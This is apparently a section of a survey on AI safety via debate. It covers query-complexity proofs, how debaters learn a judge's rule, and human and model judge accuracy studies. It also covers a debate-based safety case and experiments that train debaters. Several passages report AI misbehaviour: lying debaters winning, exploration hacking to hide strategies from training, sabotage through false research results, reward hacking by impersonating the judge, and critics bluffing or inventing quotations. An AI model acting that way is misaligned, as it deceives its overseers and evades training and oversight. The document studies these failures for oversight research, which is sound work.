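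Because every copy starts from the same saved state, Cliff can't adapt his choices to the course of the debate. But he must work out in advance which of the judge's answers to distrust, and this could be very hard. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices during the debate instead, but doesn't know how to do this when questions in different branches of the argument overlap. If the debaters have limited computation, Bob is also limited to sets with a short enough description.

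One reader of the post asked how to measure ε when the difficult questions have no answer key. The reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, which requires knowing μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little. This second method sets ε by how high it can go before progress stops, not by how often people are wrong.

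The same reader raised a more basic problem. Suppose the oracle answers whether programs halt, and the debate is about one program. The relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all answers, so Bob can rewrite every one of them. He can choose which answers to rewrite based on the question because Irving's protocol saves Cliff after the question is known. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without those answers, or if μ gives them enough weight to exceed Bob's allowance.

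### Debate query complexity

A human judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide it correctly, provided the honest debater plays optimally. The count includes bits of both the question and the transcript. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous one, and the debaters may write as much as they like.

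Take the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The string is 1011, so the answer is yes, but Alice argues for no. A circuit with three gates computes the answer. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match:

| Gate | Inputs | True output | Alice's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second bits (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | third and fourth bits (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
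| 3 | outputs of gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

Alice has to write an output for every gate and needs gate 3 to output 0, so she lies about the output of gate 2. Bob names gate 2. The judge reads its two inputs and Alice's output, sees that she wrote 1 for two matching inputs, and rules for Bob. If Alice had written the true outputs, gate 3 would have shown a 1, and Bob would have pointed to it.

For a string of a million bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates. Bob needs 20 bits to name one, and the judge reads those and three more, for a total of 23. By the same argument, any problem with a circuit of s gates has a debate query complexity of at most log₂ s + 3.

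The judge's own work can be checked in the same way. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. If that calculation takes polynomially many steps, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits (at most a constant multiple of log n). A slow human judge therefore doesn't have to run the algorithm, but must still know it well enough to tell which rule applies at the step Bob names and where to find that step's inputs.

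Debate doesn't reach beyond its usual range when the judge reads so little. Across all the values the bits could take, a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2ˡ different places, which is a polynomial number if ℓ is a constant multiple of log n. The debaters can therefore skip every round that the judge could never look at, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge might do. Since the definition allows a different table for each length of question, the resulting class is PSPACE/poly, the problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length note that depends only on the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these are exactly the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log n).

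Counting places also gives a lower limit on the number of queries. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least 20 queries. A judge that makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time needs at most about three fewer queries.

In the result of Condon and colleagues, the judge reads only a constant number of bits of a debate about a PSPACE problem. The apparent conflict with the result above comes from two differences in the setup. Their judge tosses coins to decide where to look, and the bits it reads of the original question are not counted, whereas debate query complexity counts them.

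Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their proof gives a number that small only when the judge's circuit is about as large as the input. Where n is the input length, the bound is 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 bits for one with n³ gates, both still very small compared with the transcript.

If someone proved that a problem in NP needed log n + 6 queries, the bound would also imply that any circuit for the problem needs at least 8n gates, because log s + 3 would have to be at least log n + 6. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so even a slightly larger lower bound on how much the judge must read would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

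The main difficulty for human oversight is that people's judgement has no circuit for Alice to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and judges that are themselves opaque models among their open problems. The method also makes mistakes more serious, because when the judge reads 23 bits and one of them decides the case, misreading that bit reverses the verdict.

### Judges with a short window

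The judge in these proofs can pick out single bits from anywhere in the transcript, whereas a person, or a language model with a short context, reads a few whole statements at a time. The limit on how much such a judge can read at once rarely prevents it from checking one step, because even 250 characters are enough to identify one location in a transcript far longer than any debate could produce.

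The judge may need more context to understand the step. In the circuit, gate 2 has the same rule and inputs whatever else Alice has written. In the iceberg debate, a judge who reads only the last round can't see what Alice meant by "the iceberg" earlier. Cross-examination adds the relevant earlier meaning to what the judge reads, but only if Bob knows which meaning to ask about.

A single statement can also be too long for the judge's window. The debaters can split a machine's state into bits and dispute one of them, but a person's verdict on a long document may not split into parts that can be disputed separately.

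### When the debaters have to learn the judge's rule

If both debaters know the judge's rule, they can work out the right answer from it, given enough computation. But in training, models learn what convinces a judge only from its verdicts. Lechner and colleagues argue that earlier theory has largely ignored this. That theory shows that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that a model can find it.

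Their model repeats four steps:

1. A question arrives.
2. The first debater predicts yes or no.
3. The debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. They receive the judge's verdict on that exchange.

The debaters start with a list of possible judges that includes the real one. For each possible judge, the right answer to a question is the one that the first debater can defend against every reply. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters when they make one. The verdict may not reveal it either, since a wrong answer can win if the second debater argues badly.

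Suppose there is one question and 41 possible judges. One judge always rules no. Each of the other 40 has a different secret keyword and rules yes if either debater uses it. The debaters can try two keywords per round, so they may need 20 rounds to find out whether any keyword works. If they alternate between predicting yes and no in the meantime, they make ten mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the lowest limit a learner can guarantee on its mistakes equals a quantity they call the *debate learning dimension*, which is ten in this example. They define it with a tree containing every prediction and exchange of arguments that the learner might try, along with a possible verdict on each. Each path through the tree rules out some judges. For each path, they count the mistakes the learner would have made under the remaining judge that makes this count highest. The learner takes the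 path with the lowest count, and the dimension is the largest number of mistakes that any such tree can force.

The theorem treats the two debaters as one learner with a single deterministic strategy. It counts mistakes but not computation, so learning may still be slow when the dimension is small.

Separate debaters need suitable goals. In another example, there are two possible answers and two keywords. If the first debater uses the right keyword, the judge gives the right answer. Otherwise, the judge accepts whatever the second debater says. With probability 1/4, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the wrong keyword. If the second debater agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer every time, and the first debater has no reason to change.

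Agreeing like this is optimal for a second debater that only minimises its worst-case losses, because it would lose every round to a perfect opponent whatever it did. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead, which counts only losses in rounds the debater could have won. The second debater then contradicts the first whenever it can, and the first tries an average of 1.5 wrong combinations before finding the right one. More generally, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

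Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which two debaters who minimise regret make mistakes in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The competing debater in this example keeps guessing at random on a question whose answer the judge has already revealed. This counts as optimal only because a different series of questions would have caused it just as much regret. The example therefore shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but a more sensible competitor could do much better.

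Cooperating debaters aim to make few mistakes, but developers can't reward them for this because the developers don't know the right answers. If developers rewarded both debaters whenever the judge accepted the prediction, the second debater would do best by agreeing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters without opposed rewards may collaborate at the expense of accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cooperative protocol in which two experts try to settle their disagreement in front of a weaker judge over up to five turns.

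Learning takes many more rounds and mistakes when the judge can give wrong verdicts. In the example with 40 keywords, suppose the judge may overlook the right keyword up to five times. The debaters then have to try each pair six times, which takes 120 rounds instead of 20 and leads to 60 mistakes instead of ten. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of judges, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times the dimension. For any set of judges, a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters makes at most 16 times that product of mistakes on average.

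Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction. If k labels are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a smaller term, so its error rate approaches that of the labels. But in one of the debate examples, wrong verdicts in a third of the rounds leave the debaters no better than chance.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

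Designers can tell the judge to assume that one of the two debaters is honest. Suppose Alice says there are six primes up to 16 and Bob says there are seven. The judge can't count them all and sees only that Bob hasn't found a mistake in Alice's counts. Bob's failure supports Alice's answer only if someone in the debate would have exposed a false answer.

The judge is instructed to assume that one debater is honest, but this can be false. If the correct answer is six and Alice says seven while Bob says eight, the judge will reward a false answer whoever wins. However, Alice and Bob can't both be playing optimally, because either could force a win by switching to six. It is therefore never an equilibrium for both to lie, and the instruction has to be true only of the strategies that optimal players settle on. Earlier in training, the judge may reward a lie, but honesty would have earned at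 least as much.

Without this assumption, debate would reach only NP. But the argument requires that at least one debater can find and defend the true answer. Two models that share a false belief may both argue from it, with no apparent gain to either from switching.

Most experiments make the assumption true by assigning the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. They often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that consultancy is hard for the judge because, when no contrary evidence comes up, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

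### How accurate judges have been

In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used skilled human debaters and classified the judges' mistakes. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In the 2024 study of persuasive models, honest debaters' poor choice of quotations contributed to wrong verdicts more than twice as often as judges' inattention did.

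Model judges also failed at the last step. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were about general knowledge, and in six of them the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question.

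*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after consultancy. With debate, model judges given human profiles and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of tests with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one, and each person chose a statement before and after one debate. Carro and colleagues also tested model judges, including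 some with no assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| groups of people voting after debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by a statistically significant amount, but they still ended only about eight points above chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so debate looks better on gains than on final scores. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance.

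Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly found, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

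A jury may protect against blind spots if its members don't share them. With human jurors, voting gave the best results. Increasing a panel of models from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or of personalities helped.

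Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human blind spots. They generated debates about four detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Among 369 people, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The four techniques' effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

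Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy.

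## What optimal play assumes, and what training delivers

Even with a perfect judge, each theorem assumes that the models have already reached an optimum, and the schemes define that optimum differently.

In debate, the debater with the right answer needs a strategy that beats every opponent. Suppose Alice is right about whether a quantified formula with 100 variables is true, and Bob sets half of the variables. She needs a good reply to each of the 2⁵⁰ ways he can set them. She meets only one of these in any debate, but she doesn't know in advance which.

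In amplification, the model must reach zero loss, matching the assisted human's answer on every question the tree might contain. For a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Hubinger's EXP proof uses more than 10⁶⁰ distinct questions. A training run that sampled a billion questions would miss nearly all of them, so the model would have to generalise to the rest without error. With cross-examination, an optimum may not exist, because the game with isolated copies can lack an equilibrium.

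### How errors build up

Suppose a model makes one random mistake per million calls. A chain of 2²⁰ calls, each passing on the state of a computation, contains no mistake with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(2²⁰) ≈ 0.35.

A halving tree for the same computation takes fewer rounds to train but has nearly twice as many calls, so the probability drops to 0.12. For a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ calls to be free of mistakes 99% of the time, the model could make only about one mistake in 10³² calls.

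Some mistakes do no harm. If a human asks whether at least one of two claims is true and both are, a wrong "no" about one of them doesn't change the answer. Asking again can also help, but not if the model repeats the mistake wherever the same question comes up in the tree.

In the midpoint debate about the same computation, Alice names only 20 states, but Bob's choice of halves determines which of the 2²⁰ − 1 possible midpoints she has to name. If she is wrong about one midpoint in a million and Bob doesn't know which, she will almost certainly make no mistakes in the debate. If he does know, he can steer the debate to one she gets wrong.

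| What must contain no mistake | Number of answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the chain of calls | 2²⁰ | 35% |
| the halving tree | 2²¹ − 1 | 12% |
| the path played in one debate | 20 | 99.998% |
| every path Bob could choose | 2²⁰ − 1 | 35% |

Most of Alice's work also doesn't appear in the 20 answers on the path. Her first move is to name the state after 2¹⁹ steps. If she finds it with a long chain of calls to a model, mistakes in those calls can make the move wrong.

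### The objection from physical machines

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that proofs about optimal models say nothing about the safety of real ones:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, HCH and related schemes would solve such problems.
3. Therefore, no physical machine can carry out the equilibrium strategies.
4. Existing arguments for the safety of these schemes concern equilibrium strategies.
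5. Therefore, those arguments don't establish that a machine trained with these schemes would be safe.

Ordinary computers can solve some problems outside P, but the time they need soon becomes impractical as the problems grow. A laptop can play the formula game perfectly with 20 variables, because there are only about a million settings to try. The theorems require a strategy that works at every input length, whereas a real system needs one only for the questions it will receive.

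Those questions may be in P. A third commenter imagined an AI that estimates a wind turbine's efficiency by inventing a new algorithm. In that example, the problem was always solvable in polynomial time, but nobody had written the program.

One reply to the objection is that the classes are only an analogy, with P standing for whatever the judge can do alone. The first premise then means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The objector preferred the literal reading because Hubinger's post assumes that humans can solve everything in P. But if that assumption and the first premise were both literally true, no machine could solve a problem that people couldn't.

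The analogy counters the claim of physical impossibility, because a machine can outperform its judge. It doesn't show that real models play optimally, and a model may play badly even on easy problems.

Another reply is that the theorems are like proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Real training never meets those conditions, but such a proof is still a reason to trust the algorithm more. Using the theorems to screen schemes is sensible, because if false answers would win even between perfect players, better training could make a scheme worse. But a scheme that passes this screen may still fail with the models developers actually have.

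Hubinger agreed that arguments about equilibrium may not apply to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for a scheme. He thought researchers needed to find guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium. Doubly-efficient debate solves part of this problem because its honest debater can win with a polynomial-time strategy, which a physical machine could carry out, but training still has to find that strategy.

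Unlike the Turing-machine proofs, the debate proof reflects the reason for expecting honesty to win, and this difference matters when play is not optimal. Suppose Alice's computation has one false step among 2²⁰, so Bob must pick the half containing it 20 times in a row. If he picks correctly 90% of the time, he exposes her in 12% of debates, and at 99% he exposes her in 82%, so he has an incentive to improve. But if she uses an obfuscated argument, he may be unable to do much better than 50%, and at 50% he exposes her about once in a million debates.

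### Agreement across exponentially many tasks

Unlimited computation would not remove every obstacle. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a process in which people and AIs exchange messages until they agree. They start with different beliefs about a task and stop when their estimates of its objective differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one person, one AI and one task, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

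D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task. If describing a state takes 100 bits, D can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that they need that many messages. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, under which no protocol can avoid an exponential cost when the number of tasks or agents is exponential. Limited computation and noisy messages add further exponential slowdowns.

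Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which two provers must agree exactly. This describes the debate game poorly, because Alice and Bob never have to agree. The midpoint debate can settle a question about 2¹⁰⁰ steps in 100 rounds because the judge only needs to know who won.

The lower bound is more relevant to training. Amplification requires a model to match the assisted human on exponentially many questions. If those questions had nothing in common, no feasible amount of feedback could cover them. Amplification therefore relies on patterns that let the model generalise from the questions it was trained on. Nayebi similarly suggests that alignment is more feasible when the huge number of task states can be avoided.

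### Play that is only nearly optimal

Irving and colleagues did not expect any practical system to play optimally. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed arguments, but admitted that they had no solid argument for this. They also expected behaviour near the optimum to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values making a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

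A nearly optimal reward doesn't guarantee honesty. In the earlier example of Li and colleagues' protocol, an Alice who lied every time could still win 63 debates out of 64, and so earn more than 98% of the maximum reward. If Bob plays the protocol's strategy, we can guarantee that Alice lies in less than 1% of debates only if she loses fewer than one debate in 6,400.

It is a separate question whether training can get close to the optimum at all. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that might prevent it:

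1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws.
2. Since neither is lying any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues took some hope from these successes but knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably on optimal play.

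### Equilibrium as a claim to support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to support four claims:

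1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm in the setting where it works.

In the complexity theorems, equilibrium is an assumption. Here it is the first thing the developer has to show, and the claim has three parts:

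| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| suitable debaters exist and need only realistic amounts of computation | a mathematical proof | training may not find them |
| training has reached a local equilibrium | further training brings little gain, and the outputs look reasonable | better strategies may exist further away |
| the local equilibrium is approximately global | guarantees that the models have explored the best strategies | nobody knows how to obtain robust guarantees |

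Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob, her opponent. If her reward barely falls, this suggests she wasn't holding back. But the test depends on how well Bob searches, since her reward would also stay the same if he held back too.

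The sketch tolerates some errors because it limits the damage they can do. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They keep using debate to evaluate the agent's actions and keep training it on the results. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1%, the developers should expect about one maximally harmful action, so the sketch only works in settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster.

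Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. Apart from exploration, they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### Experiments that train debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first increase in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. An earlier attempt had found no significant increase. As *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out, both studies made debaters argue for a wrong answer half the time. They therefore couldn't show whether debaters who choose their own answers learn to choose true ones.

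In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. Alice, the first debater, chooses her own answer and writes a solution. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticises it. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The judge does not learn during training.

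On problems held back from training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when she trained by debating Bob, 72.6% when she trained against the judge without Bob, and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on the true answers.

The larger difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. With Bob, it stayed close to that peak, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training without Bob, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob.

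The team also looked for cycles by matching each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. This is good evidence that play had become fairly stable, but stability doesn't establish a global equilibrium. The team could also have missed slow cycles, because it only matched debaters from nearby stages of training.

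A further experiment suggests that Bob could have done better. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the team trained him on the true answers, but made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Either way, Bob's performance may level off before he learns to use everything he can recognise.

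The debates were stable only with a length limit on Bob's critiques, which the team set at up to 150 words. Without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he still earned reward for attacking them.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff and invent quotations. With a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge, but she used capital letters and accused Bob. Debate improved the solutions but did not make the arguments about them honest.

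*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post from July 2026, found a similar split. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct debated competition mathematics problems. One proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and either Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model acted as judge. Each training step used 512 debates, and a 100-step run cost about $250.

With the weaker judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training the proposer alone against the judge, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. In the four-turn debates, both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions, and the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in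 the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer could still learn because training compared the reward for each attempt with the average over eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, correct solutions would still earn more on average. The post treats its results as preliminary because they come from a single random seed and more effort went into the debate prompts than into those for the proposer alone.

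In both experiments, the critic earned its reward by having the proposal rejected, so it had no honest way to win when the proposal was correct. These results show that a small change to the rules can remove one debater's reason to be honest. They don't refute the 2018 hope that both debaters tell the truth at equilibrium, because in the original game Bob can give the same answer as Alice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) approximates training by generating many arguments and selecting those the judge rates highest. For each of 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest could lower accuracy, notably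 on programming. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

By contrast, the Google DeepMind team found in preliminary tests that training with a fixed critic worked no better than training Alice alone, and concluded that Bob had to learn alongside her. Long training may give Alice time to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions may not. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might help with stronger selection or harder questions.

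Prover-estimator debate has stronger guarantees against obfuscated arguments but was harder to train. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debated questions about long texts, and larger models gave the final verdicts.

Neither player learned much. In the main experiment, with the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Training the largest model for 120 steps took four days and didn't solve the problem.

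Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain it, though they list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. Their estimator was trained directly on the larger models' verdicts on its subclaims, an advantage the protocol doesn't provide. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment is evidence that the equilibrium can be hard to reach, but it doesn't show whether debaters who reached it would be honest.
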